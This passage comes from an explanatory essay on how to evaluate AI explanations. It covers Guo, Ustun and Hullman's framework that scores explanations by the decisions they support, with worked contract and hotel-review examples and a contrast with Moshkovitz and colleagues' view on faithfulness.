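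Few people are that careful, which is a good reason not to have everyone review every answer from a very accurate AI. But it doesn't justify withholding evidence that settles a case beyond doubt, such as a clause that contradicts the date above it. She could also pass doubtful answers to an expert instead of replacing them herself.

There may still be reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post on evaluating explanations, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, raised the question of responsibility. A radiologist who has to answer for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a tool whose output she can only accept on faith, even if it is more accurate than the average expert. Suppose she is right 85 per cent of the time alone, the AI 95 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent when the AI explains itself. If she would not use the AI without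 an explanation, her patients are better off with one, although they would be better off still if she copied every answer.

This argument supports giving her some way to review the AI, but not every explanation provides one. If an explanation persuades her to sign off on wrong diagnoses, she takes the blame for errors she had no real chance of preventing.

Another reader argued that explanations show respect for people, and that this can matter more than the measured outcome. He imagined an AI that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then raise her expected regret, but she may have values that expected regret doesn't capture. Hullman agreed that an account of explanations should cover cases where researchers have misdescribed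 the decision problem.

### Evaluating an explanation for a stated decision

Hullman's post introduces a proposal that covers several of these purposes. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ask researchers to first state the decision an explanation is for. This means specifying the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, how likely each possible value of that fact is beforehand, and a score for every outcome.

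In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy, and 0.5 for not ordering one. In another, a developer chooses how to change a model, and her score is the new model's accuracy on fresh data. An explanation that shows a model relies on snow could raise the developer's score even if it were useless for labelling an individual photograph.

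The researchers then calculate how well an ideal decision maker could do, much as in the 2024 framework for measuring reliance, which Guo and Hullman also helped write. Suppose, for example, that half of an office manager's contracts require two months' notice and half require three. Her AI assistant always highlights the right clause but misreads it half the time, so its answer is no better than a guess.

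An ideal reader takes in the whole contract at once and is always right, but the real manager has only five minutes. Without the highlighting, she finds the clause in 60 per cent of contracts and guesses in the rest, so she gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent right. With the highlighting, she finds the clause in 95 per cent and gets 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5 per cent right.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
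|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that information about the case could be worth | Ideal reader with the contract − best guess without it | 100 − 50 = 50 points |
| Potential complementary value: what people's own decisions leave to gain | Ideal reader with the contract − ideal reader who knows only the manager's unaided answers | 100 − 80 = 20 points |
| Behavioural value: what people actually gain from the explanation | Manager with highlighting − manager without it | 97.5 − 80 = 17.5 points |

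The highlighting doesn't help the ideal reader, who scores 100 per cent with or without it, because it only repeats words she has already read. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that no explanation can help such a reader if it is calculated only from the AI's answer and inputs she can see, because the calculation can select or rearrange information but can't add any.

Real people can benefit because they miss relevant facts or fail to choose the best action even when they know them. Highlighting can make the facts easier to find, and an explanation can show whether the AI used them sensibly. With unlimited time, the manager would find every clause herself, so the highlighting would save her effort without making her more accurate. Researchers would see that benefit only if the score included time.

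### What the proposal reveals about earlier experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used these measures to reanalyse Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' experiments on beer and book reviews. Explanations had made little difference to accuracy on the beer and book reviews. The reanalysis suggests this was because most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect. The researchers argue that calculating this beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result.

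On the hotel reviews, highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so most of the gain may have come from people accepting more of the AI's answers, whichever words were highlighted. A reader could not tell this from the behavioural value alone.

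The theoretic value can also make a task look more promising than it is, because it compares the ideal reader with someone who has neither the case nor the AI's answer. It therefore includes any gain people could get by copying the AI. This may be why the hotel reviews look promising here, although the 2024 analysis found they left little room to outperform the AI.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. They argue that an explanation can help without revealing the right answer, for instance by showing when the AI is unreliable. The experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues supports this, because people rejected wrong predictions after seeing that the AI had misjudged similar cases. Verification is therefore not necessary in principle, but Fok and Weld mainly claim that explanations rarely help without it, and a mathematical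 argument cannot show how often explanations help in practice without verification.

The proposal has had less testing outside ordinary decisions. In one auditing demonstration, the task was to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns found inside it. Three patterns contained nearly all the useful information, but showing three to five patterns raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. A language model stood in for the human auditors, so the demonstration shows how to apply the measures but not how much people would gain.

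### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want researchers to state what an explanation is for and to test it on that task. They used a language model to help classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

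Practitioners also seem to lack guidance. Fifteen of the 34 surveyed said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, although 26 had found explanations at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a checklist for judging whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness, names a real use, and evaluates the explanation with people in that setting.

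They consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep-learning researchers could judge a new method by whether its predictions became more accurate, while explainability researchers have no comparably clear sign of progress. The scores that Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose could provide one for decisions with a known right answer. These scores would be harder to apply to the physics student, because researchers would first have to decide what counts as a good choice for her.

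Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful explanation, and would judge an explanation by the decisions people make with it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, by contrast, consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, because an explanation that claims to describe a model should be true of that model. They make an exception when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. This covers the office manager reading a cancellation clause, but not the developer who needs to know why her model mistakes huskies for wolves.
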